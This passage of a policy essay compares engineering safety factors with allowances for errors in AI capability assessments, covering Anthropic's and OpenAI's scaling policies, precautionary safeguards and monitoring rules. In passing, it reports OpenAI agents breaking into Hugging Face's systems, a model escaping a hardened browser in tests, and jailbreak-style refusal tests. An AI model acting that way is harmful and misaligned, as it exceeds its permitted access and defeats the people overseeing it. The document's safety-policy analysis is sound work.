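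The factor of 0.5 on live load in the wind rule reflects an approximation called Turkstra's rule. Under this approximation, the worst combination occurs when one load reaches its lifetime maximum while the others are at ordinary levels. The approximation can be unsafe if two loads are likely to come near their maximums at the same time.

A similar shortcut could remove most of the excess from adding up three separate 5% AI allowances. The sum is 4.9 standard deviations, but 2.85 would be enough if the errors were independent. The Eurocode sets the allowance for the leading load at its full distance from the average, and the allowance for each accompanying load at 40% as much. A developer that treated the three errors this way would allow 1.645 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4), or 2.96 standard deviations. That allowance would be too small if a single invention enlarged two of the errors at once.

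European code writers relied on existing practice even more openly. BSI says partial factors can be set either by statistical evaluation of data or by "calibration to a long experience of building tradition". It says the second was the leading principle for most of the factors in the Eurocodes available at the time, and that code writers rarely use full probability calculations because they often lack the data.

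### Carrying safety over to a new material

Suppose that engineers have long built satisfactory beams whose average strength is 2.0 times the average load. The scatter is 0.13 for strength and 0.20 for load, so the index is

ln 2.0 / √(0.13² + 0.20²) = 0.693 / 0.239 = 2.9

A new material has a strength scatter of 0.25, which raises the combined scatter to 0.320. To keep the same index, the natural logarithm of the new ratio must be 2.9 × 0.320, or 0.93, so the ratio is about 2.5. Engineers need tests of the new material's strength to set this ratio, but they don't need a record of its failures.

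The load scatter of 0.20 might be a poor estimate, so the table repeats the calculation with other values, both for the material above and for a material that varies only slightly more than the old one.

| Assumed scatter of the load | Index of the old design | Calculated chance of failure | Ratio for a new material with scatter 0.15 | Ratio for a new material with scatter 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
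| 0.10 | 4.2 | 1 in 84,000 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.20 | 2.9 | 1 in 550 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.30 | 2.1 | 1 in 59 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The calculated chance of failure changes by a factor of more than 1,000, but the ratio for the similar material barely changes because the same error affects both the old and new designs. If the engineers had aimed for a fixed index of 2.9 instead of the old design's own index, that ratio would have ranged from 1.7 to 2.65.

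This protection weakens as the new material becomes less like the old one. For a scatter of 0.25, the ratio ranges from 2.3 to 3.1, about as wide as the range for a fixed index. The errors also cancel only if engineers make the same assumptions in both calculations. CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), a draft of the code's second generation from the European standards committee, requires this in code calibration.

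An AI regulator could benefit in the same way. If it accepted the current allowance for hacking and wanted an equally safe one for biology, an error shared by both conversions of test scores into effective compute would partly cancel. But the regulator would have to be right to accept the hacking allowance.

### Where judgement entered

Many of the inputs to these seemingly objective calculations were judgements. The scatter of 0.13 for a steel beam combines three measured values: 0.10 for the strength of the steel, 0.05 for the beam's dimensions and 0.06 for the difference between predicted and tested strength. The scatter of loads was harder to measure. Ellingwood and his colleagues used 0.10 for dead load, 0.25 for live load and 0.37 for wind, while the scatter for earthquakes was above 1.00. These figures include errors in the load models, which engineers often had to estimate from experience.

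Where data were scarce, the National Bureau of Standards suggested asking for a range that should contain about 95% of the values. If *a* and *b* are the ends of the range, the scatter is

(*b* − *a*) / (2 × (*a* + *b*))

A range of 80 to 120 gives a scatter of 0.10. But experts' ranges are often too narrow, and if this one contained only 70% of the values, the scatter would be 0.19.

The authors also considered what designers would accept when they chose the factors. The best factor for dead load was about 1.1, but they set it at 1.2 because they doubted that the profession would accept one so low. They gave live load and snow the same factor of 1.6 to keep the rules simple. They weighted the different situations using their best estimates rather than extensive data, though the results depended more on the range of situations than on the weights.

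Setting the reliability targets involved the most judgement. According to the calculations, existing designs were less reliable against wind and earthquakes than against weight and snow, and the authors had to decide whether to preserve the difference. They preserved it and gave the profession four options. Engineers could show that their simplified wind and earthquake calculations were more cautious than they looked, show that designs for ordinary loads were safer than necessary, explain why lower safety was appropriate for wind and earthquakes, or raise the wind and earthquake loads or their factors. The authors thought there were arguments for and against each option, and that the whole profession should debate them.

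Ravindra and Galambos had made a similar choice for steel connections. Because a connection's failure can have very serious consequences and strengthening it costs little, they set its target probability of failure about 300 times lower than that of a beam or column. The 1980 report describes that figure as arbitrary.

### Probabilities that are only notional

The engineers did not claim that their probabilities predicted how often buildings would fail. In the 1980 report, a probability calculated from the index without knowing the true distributions is "notional", meaning useful at best for comparison. BSI likewise describes the Eurocode's failure probabilities as operational values for calibrating codes and comparing structures, not necessarily actual failure rates.

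The reliability indices in the American and European codes don't show which code's beams are safer, because they were calculated with different assumptions. The American target for ordinary loads was 3.0 over 50 years, and the Eurocode's recommended minimum for ordinary buildings is 3.8. Taken literally, these are chances of failure of about 1 in 740 and 1 in 14,000, which would make European beams nearly 20 times less likely to fail. But the Eurocode calculation used normal distributions for variable loads, for simplicity, although BSI concedes that extreme-value distributions would be more appropriate. The American study used an extreme-value distribution for the maximum live load.

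The index also omits human error, which codes address through supervision. The Eurocode suggests three levels, one for each of three classes of building. An outside organisation should check the design and inspect the construction of a grandstand or concert hall, while the designer of a greenhouse can check their own work. A code may also raise the load factors by 10% for the most important buildings, but BSI notes that other measures, such as stricter checking, are normally preferable.

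That suggests separating ordinary variation from mistakes in AI assessments. An allowance could cover the ordinary variation in how much capability testers elicit from a model. If a tester accidentally runs a model with a harness that deletes its reasoning, having a second team check the set-up would be a better remedy than a larger allowance for everyone.

### Designing from a few tests

Annex D of the Eurocode covers new products that have had only a few strength tests, and the second generation of the code keeps the annex, according to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service. The designer takes the average strength in the tests and subtracts a multiple of the scatter. The multiple is larger when there are fewer tests and smaller when the designer already knows the scatter from earlier work.

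The required level of safety follows from the index. The Eurocode assigns 0.8 of the index to strength, so an index of 3.8 puts the design strength 3.04 standard deviations below the average. About 1 specimen in 850 would fall below that level, which is close to 0.1%. For exactly 0.1%, the predictive bound used for the five invented gaps gives the following multipliers.

| Number of tests | Scatter estimated from the tests | Scatter known from earlier work |
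|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.8 | 3.57 |
| 5 | 7.86 | 3.39 |
| 10 | 4.51 | 3.24 |
| 30 | 3.45 | 3.14 |
| Unlimited | 3.09 | 3.09 |

Suppose that five steel brackets fail at 100 kilonewtons on average, with a scatter of 0.10, and that strengths are lognormal. If the manufacturer knows the scatter only from these tests, the design strength is about 46 kilonewtons. Five more tests with the same average and scatter would raise it to about 64 kilonewtons. If the manufacturer instead knew from similar brackets that the scatter was 0.10, the original five tests would give a design strength of about 71 kilonewtons.

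Knowing the standard deviation in advance would change an AI allowance even more. At a 0.1% chance of exceedance, the five invented gaps gave an allowance of about 930x. If the developer knew from earlier work that the standard deviation was 0.312 on the logarithmic scale, the allowance would be about 38x. Using that figure would be legitimate only if the earlier gaps varied for the same reasons and by the same amount as the new ones. A manufacturer of brackets can often establish this by testing more brackets, but few public AI cases are comparable with one another.

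When the scatter is unknown, the reliability target matters as much as the number of tests. The draft that CEN circulated in 2020 would calculate design values from tests using the one-year reliability index, which is 4.7 for ordinary buildings, instead of the 50-year index of 3.8. If strength still received 0.8 of the index, the multiplier for five tests with unknown scatter would rise to 14.9, and the design strength of the brackets would fall from 46 kilonewtons to 23. With known scatter, it would fall only from 71 to 66. BSI's *Eurocode* (2023) is the current British edition of the second generation, but the first generation still applies in the United Kingdom until 30 March 2028.

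The draft also sets conditions that a formula can't replace. The people involved should agree on a test plan in advance, and the specimens should be a representative sample of what builders will use. If the product could fail in more than one way, pilot tests should first establish which is critical. The public record of AI gaps, which nobody planned as a sample, meets none of these conditions.

### Objections to copying the past

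Calibrating to existing practice can preserve its faults, the most visible of which was uneven reliability between materials. In the 1980 study, the reliability index ranged from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to more than 7 for certain brick walls. If the index is taken at face value, builders were wasting a great deal of brick or taking too much risk with metal.

The authors replied that a national standard for loads should not decide this. They fixed the load factors for all materials, so that designers could combine steel, concrete and brick in one building without confusion, and left each material's committee to choose its own strength factor and target. The committees knew which materials give warning before they fail and how serious each kind of failure would be. In one illustration, lowering the index for brick walls from 7.5 to 5.0 would raise the share of calculated strength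 that designers could count on from 22% to 41%.

They also defended gradual change. Codes evolve cautiously, and the new rules were meant to produce much the same designs overall while removing the worst inconsistencies within each material. This is reasonable if the existing designs are safe, but a large difference between materials can then persist for as long as the committees tolerate it.

The authors gave a different defence of the lower indices for wind and earthquakes. Walls and cladding help a frame to resist the wind, and when one member weakens, others take over part of its load. The calculations treated members one at a time and left these effects out, so the true reliability might be higher than calculated. Structures also did not seem to have problems that would indicate a lower level of safety. The authors admitted that they could not quantify many of these effects.

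That defence relies on the absence of trouble, as did the case for calibrating to the steel code. Galambos argued that the American steel specification, first published in 1921, had produced satisfactory structures, and that without serious and consistent complaints engineers had to assume that its probability of failure was at least acceptable. Half a century of use is evidence that the factors were not much too small, but it is poor evidence on whether they were too large, because an overly strong beam causes no complaints.

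Past success is also weaker evidence for new kinds of structure. Low working stresses had once kept beams from sagging or vibrating, so designers seldom needed to check for either. High-strength steel, prestressed concrete and lighter structures then made those checks necessary far more often. The 2020 draft therefore lets engineers take a target from existing designs only if the structures have the same material, similar uses, similar structural layouts and the same dominant loads. Otherwise they use the code's general targets. An AI regulator that adopted this condition would need to decide whether to treat a new training method like a new material.

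## What can be done when an allowance cannot be fitted?

A developer without enough data to fit an allowance can still choose one by judgement, assume that a model is over the threshold until tests show otherwise, test more often, or prepare responses to early warning signs. It can also drop the allowance and argue each case separately. Whichever it chooses, it can record assessment gaps so that it can fit an allowance later. At ten comparable gaps a year, it would need about six years of records to support an allowance that covers 95% of gaps with 95% confidence.

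### How far the engineering precedent goes

Engineers who calibrated their codes to existing practice had decades of standing buildings, materials that behave the same way every year, tests they could repeat, and common units for load and strength. AI developers have no long record or common unit, their materials are only partly stable, and they can repeat only some of their tests.

The American steel specification was about 50 years old when Galambos argued from its record, while Anthropic published the first policy with AI capability thresholds only in September 2023. The AI record is also harder to interpret. People load a floor every day, so a floor that has stood for 50 years has passed many trials. If nobody has built a weapon with a model's help, the model may have been too weak, or nobody capable may have tried.

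A finished model's weights do not change, but the techniques for drawing out its abilities do, and so does the pace at which new models improve. Testers can run a model on the same task thousands of times, whereas an engineer can test a bracket to failure only once. However, the engineer's test produces the failure that matters. Nobody can ethically let a novice build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so AI testers have to rely on substitute tasks.

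The lack of a common unit weakens the analogy with engineering most. Engineers can calculate a reliability index only if they measure load and strength on the same scale, and AI testers have no such scale for test scores and thresholds.

Structural codes also began with figures that committees chose by judgement and researchers later revised, which is a good argument against waiting for perfect data before setting a simple number. But a designer in 1950 could calculate whether a beam met the code's stress limit, while Anthropic could not confirm that its sixfold buffer existed. The buffer also lasted only 13 months, too short for experience to show whether six was sensible.

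### Choosing a number openly

A developer could announce that it will keep a sixfold gap in effective compute, that the figure is a judgement, and that it will review the figure in a year. This would commit the developer before it knows the next model's score. If several companies used the same figure, outsiders could compare them, and a regulator could raise the figure after a bad surprise without settling which distribution is right.

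Anthropic's first buffer came close to this, and its later 4x trigger was also a convention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says in a footnote that estimating the effects of later modification or theft is "very difficult given the state of research today".

The obvious drawback is that the number may be wrong. An allowance that is too small lets dangerous models pass, while one that is too large leads the developer to put heavy safeguards on harmless models, which causes refusals and delays for users.

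One way to choose an allowance without a fit is to convert it into time. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the baseline of Anthropic's 2026 policy, a series of models comes within 6x of a threshold about ten months before reaching it. A 6x allowance therefore brings the stronger safeguards forward by about ten months, an 18x allowance by 16 months and a 68x allowance by 23. If progress were twice as fast, each period would be half as long. A regulator may find it easier to judge whether ten months of early safeguards is reasonable than whether six is the right multiple. The conversion still assumes that the developer can measure how far a model is from the threshold in effective compute.

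### Assuming that the model is over the threshold

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as over the threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The policy anticipated that there could be "a substantial period" in which the company could not rule out the risk, even though the model was not demonstrably close to the threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not determined that the model needed them. They include classifiers that block help with weapons and more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had warned that a model in the near future might need these protections. According to the company's report on the decision, Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some tasks that stand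 in for steps in making a weapon. The report also says that Anthropic expected to have to refine the protections and wanted to start before they were required. It reserved the right to remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

Further testing did not quickly settle how much biological risk Anthropic's models posed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" for this risk. The models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

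OpenAI had to make a similar decision about Astra and got an answer much sooner. On 7 August, after a few days of internal evaluations, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. It confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later.

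Several kinds of evidence supported the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known security flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included some of the material, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

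The difference in subject probably explains much of the difference in speed. A tester can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated machine and see whether the attack works, but can test its biological weapons capability only through substitutes. So assuming the worst may be temporary for hacking but open-ended for biology.

Both companies reported drawbacks to their precautions. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add moderate computing costs and sometimes block legitimate questions. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the model use it covered. OpenAI's work was also delayed by a two-week pause in some training, but the pause followed an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so the whole delay should not be attributed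 to caution about Astra.

These two decisions cannot show how often the precaution is unnecessary, because OpenAI's proved right and it was unclear whether Anthropic's was. But precaution has a known weakness. A company that must adopt expensive safeguards when it can't rule out that its model has reached a threshold has a reason to decide that it can. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that Anthropic cited a similar incentive under its old policy as one reason for replacing it.

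Precaution also works only if the stronger safeguards exist. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but it now thinks some of the protections it had planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". A developer that could not provide the necessary safeguards would have to stop work or accept the risk.

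### Testing more often

A shorter interval between assessments leaves less time for capabilities to grow. The table shows growth over four intervals at METR's slowest and fastest doubling times from January 2026.

| Time between assessments | Growth if ability doubles every 196 days | Growth if ability doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| 3 months | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 6 months | 1.9x | 4.2x |
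| 12 months | 3.6x | 17x |

With monthly tests, the developer hardly needs to know the true pace. The fast estimate is only about 14% above the slow one after a month, but more than double it after six. (These figures are for METR's time horizons, and growth in effective compute may differ.)

Frequent testing, however, does not reduce the elicitation shortfall and may increase it. Anthropic stopped testing every three months after one round finished three days late. According to its policy page, the round was late because the teams were improving their elicitation. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a trigger, so a monthly schedule would have left almost no time between assessments.

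Suppose a thorough assessment underestimates ability by a factor of 2 and a rushed one by a factor of 4. At the fast pace, the gap between measured and actual ability grows to about 8x by the next test if thorough tests are run every six months, and to about 5x if rushed tests are run every month. At the slow pace, the gaps are 3.8x for the thorough test and 4.5x for the rushed one. In this example, monthly testing is better only if ability doubles in less than about 152 days. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, which is close enough to that threshold to make the choice uncertain.

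A developer could combine the two by running a full assessment every six months and a short automated one every month, using the same tasks and settings each time. The short test would measure only growth, and the full one would look for abilities that the usual methods miss. But since METR's estimate of a model's time horizon can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a monthly rise of 10% to 30% would be hard to distinguish from noise until several months of results had accumulated.

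More assessments also mean more chances of an exceedance. If the chance is 5% each time and the gaps are independent, a developer that tests twice a year has a 10% chance of at least one exceedance in the year, and one that tests monthly has a 46% chance. With more frequent testing, though, each exceedance would be shorter, because the next test would usually detect it.

### Planning for surprises in the ground

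Soil resembles AI more than steel does, because it varies from site to site and engineers see only small samples of it before they build. The American engineer Ralph Peck addressed this in *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969). According to *What is the observational method?*, a guide from the Institution of Civil Engineers, he argued that engineers put great effort into site investigations that still gave them an incomplete picture.

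Under Peck's method, engineers design for the most likely conditions instead of the worst. Before building starts, they choose what to measure, such as how far a wall moves, and decide what they will do if the measurements are worse than expected. They might plan to install extra props if the wall moves a certain distance. The plan replaces part of the safety margin they would otherwise have built in.

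Van Baars, in *Conditions for the use of the observational method in geotechnical engineering*, gives an example of how measuring a structure can replace strengthening it. A beam stands over four vases worth €100,000, and a third pillar under it would cost €1,500. The builder doesn't know the beam's exact height and width, so the calculated chance of failure is 1.71% and the expected loss is €1,711, slightly more than the pillar costs. The builder then puts a safe test load on the beam and measures how far it bends. Even if it bends 80% more than expected, the chance of failure falls to about 0.6% and the expected loss to €628, so the pillar is no longer worth buying.

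The test is informative because the beam's dimensions determine both how far it bends and when it breaks. If the builder knew the dimensions but not the strength of the material, and strength were unrelated to stiffness, the test would not help estimate the risk. In van Baars's other example, engineers measure an embankment's settlement after 100 days to predict its settlement years later. But different processes control early and late settlement, so early settlement 8% greater than expected raises the chance of exceeding the permitted later settlement only from 12.0% to 13.9%.

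An AI developer would face the same problem in choosing which indicators to watch. A rising score on puzzle games may be a poor guide to how much a model could help with weapons. A better indicator would depend on the same abilities as the threat. For hacking, that could be the model's success at finding flaws in real software.

Van Baars lists nine conditions for using the method, and AI meets only some of them. There is enough uncertainty to justify it, and a developer can strengthen the safeguards later on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on a stolen copy. The method also requires enough time between the warning and the danger. Suppose a model is 6x below a threshold and the developer sets an alarm at 3x below. If ability grows smoothly, ninefold a year, the developer has six months to respond after the alarm, or three if the pace doubles. But if one new technique raises ability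 sixfold at once, the model reaches the threshold without warning. Engineers call a similar problem brittle behaviour, in which a material can fail without first deforming noticeably more.

Another condition is that no extreme load arrives before the engineers can reinforce a light design. An AI developer can't guarantee this, because attackers may try the model on the day of release. Van Baars also describes a safer version, which starts with a normal design and lightens it if the measurements are favourable. Anthropic's plan for Opus 4 resembled this, as the company applied the stronger protections first and was prepared to relax them. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Starting with the stronger design is more burdensome at first, but an error in the forecast leads to unnecessary refusals instead of a dangerous release.

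OpenAI's monitoring rules are an example of responses fixed in advance. When the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule responds to what a model does rather than what it is able to do, so a developer would need an equivalent rule about test results for a capability allowance. For example, the developer could set a score at which it would restrict hacking requests to vetted users within a day.

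### Arguing each case without a margin

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has moved furthest from a fixed allowance. It explains that the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It recommends that developers at a threshold make a "strong argument" for safety. At the threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for example, they should argue that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but does not promise to follow every recommendation on its own. It does promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for the weapons threshold.

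The best reason for this approach is that developers can test safeguards far more often than they can observe assessment gaps. In one set of OpenAI tests that tried to trick models into giving disallowed help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. A testing team can make thousands of such attempts and measure the failure rate fairly precisely, while developers may get only one measurement of an assessment gap in six months.

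If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's own refusals, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other protections behind the refusals, including classifiers and account checks, so the chance of obtaining useful help should be lower. But the measured rate may not hold for new attacks, because attackers learn from their failures and may find methods that the existing safeguards don't stop.

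Safety arguments also tend to need an allowance themselves. Anthropic expects in its policy that an early safety case about sabotage by AI systems may rely heavily on the limits of what the systems can do. A developer that makes such a case needs to know how far below the dangerous level its model is, and how wrong the tests might be. The same applies to stolen weights, because theft removes most safeguards on use. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice still have to incorporate a "safety margin".

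Anthropic concedes that actors may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund note that until such bodies exist, the company largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They were at first rather negative about the 2026 policy because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They became more positive because the company was publishing more about its reasoning and had not weakened its existing protections. They also thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep.

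### False precision or judgement in hindsight

An unfitted number such as 6x can mislead people because it looks like a measurement, and readers may assume that someone has shown it to be safe. A company may then train models right up to the limit and regard anything outside it as harmless. The number can also stay in use after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply, especially once other companies copy it.

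Without a number set in advance, the company decides how much distance is "sufficient" after it has seen the result. Suppose reasonable people would accept any allowance between 3x and 10x, and a new model comes out 5x below the threshold. A company that wants to release it can choose 4x and give sensible reasons, while a company that had committed to 6x could not release it. This can happen without bad faith. An assessor can argue that a model cannot help someone build a weapon by finding one step at which the model seems to fail, but arguing the opposite requires showing that every step is within reach.

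A company that makes its judgement after seeing the result can also choose caution, as happened with Opus 4. But its willingness to be cautious may change with competition or its finances, and outsiders can't check a commitment whose size was never stated.

Judgement in hindsight is a more serious problem than false precision, because a developer can do a lot to prevent false precision but can't make up for a missing commitment once it has seen the result. To prevent false precision, it can publish the number with the range it considered, call it a judgement, and set a date after which the number lapses unless renewed.

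However, the company must be able to check the number. If it cannot measure effective compute in a risk domain, it should set in advance a score on a named test, the test's settings and the response to that score. The size of the allowance would then be implicit, but the company still could not change the rule after seeing the result.

### A record that would allow a fit later

A useful record would have to start at the assessment, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a tester's forecast or settings a year later. The developer would log the following for every assessed model.

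| What to log | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model, with a saved copy | A later team has to test the same weights |
| The result on every task, including failures | Analysts can recalculate the score if the tasks or the unit change |
| Prompts, tools, harness, number of attempts and computation used | A later team can tell whether a better method already existed |
| Hours of work and the skills of the testers | A small effort may leave a larger shortfall |
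| The 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the best score expected in six months | Analysts can check whether the forecasts were too narrow |
| The allowance, if any, and the reasons for it | A gap becomes a documented surprise only in comparison with what the assessors allowed for |

The developer would retest each model on dates fixed in advance, for example three, six and twelve months after the assessment. Retesting only when somebody reports a surprise would bias the record toward large gaps between the original and later scores. The retest team should be different from the original one and free to use the best methods available by then. It should also repeat the original test with the original settings, so that a change in the testing software isn't mistaken for a gain in ability. If an outsider gets a higher score from the model between the fixed dates, the developer would add the result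 and mark it as unscheduled.

The retest team would also record whether the technique behind each gain existed at the first assessment, to separate elicitation shortfall from post-release enhancement. It would run the developer's newest model on the same tasks to measure capability growth, so that analysts could later adjust old gaps if the pace of growth changed.

The developer should keep the raw results and, where it can, convert them into units of effective compute. The conversion needs a series of models trained in the same way with different, known amounts of computation. Suppose models trained with 1, 4 and 16 units of computation solve 20%, 35% and 50% of the tasks. An enhancement that raises the first model from 20% to 35% is then worth a fourfold increase in training computation. The conversion fails where small models solve nothing or large ones solve everything, so some gaps will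 have only a lower bound. The analyst should record these lower bounds instead of leaving the gaps out, since they may be the largest.

Companies are unlikely to share such records with competitors, so an outside body would have to pool them in confidence. The EU's AI Office is a natural candidate because signatories of the Code already report to it. A government testing institute or an independent auditor could also do it, provided that developers do not choose which cases it sees. For each domain, the body could publish the number of gaps, their median and spread, and how often they exceeded the allowances. With only a few developers, these figures might identify one, so the body may need to wait until several companies have contributed to a domain before publishing.

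If five developers each made two assessments a year in the same domain, they would supply ten cases a year. The table shows how long it would take for the largest gap on record to be a valid allowance with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution of gaps. The last column assumes that gaps from the same year have a correlation of 0.3, because new techniques spread between companies, and that gaps from different years are independent. Ten cases from one year then provide about as much information as 2.7 independent cases.

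| Share of gaps the allowance should cover | Independent cases needed | Years at ten independent cases a year | Years if each year's gaps are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 1.4 | about 5 |
| 90% | 29 | 2.9 | about 11 |
| 95% | 59 | 5.9 | about 22 |
| 99% | 299 | 30 | about 110 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 300 | about 1,100 |

An allowance that covers 80% or 90% of gaps could therefore be available within a few years if the cases are nearly independent. Two years of data would give 20 gaps. If these had the same average and scatter as the five invented gaps and followed a lognormal distribution, the allowance would fall from 68x to 19x.

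These times also assume that the cases stay comparable while the record grows. METR's estimates of progress have changed substantially within three years, so a record that takes six years to build may combine several different periods. The elicitation shortfall might be the easiest part to calibrate, since it depends on how well people test a fixed model and not directly on how fast the next one improves. Testers might get better at finding hidden abilities as they learn from the record. An allowance based on older gaps would then be too large, which is safer than one that is too small.
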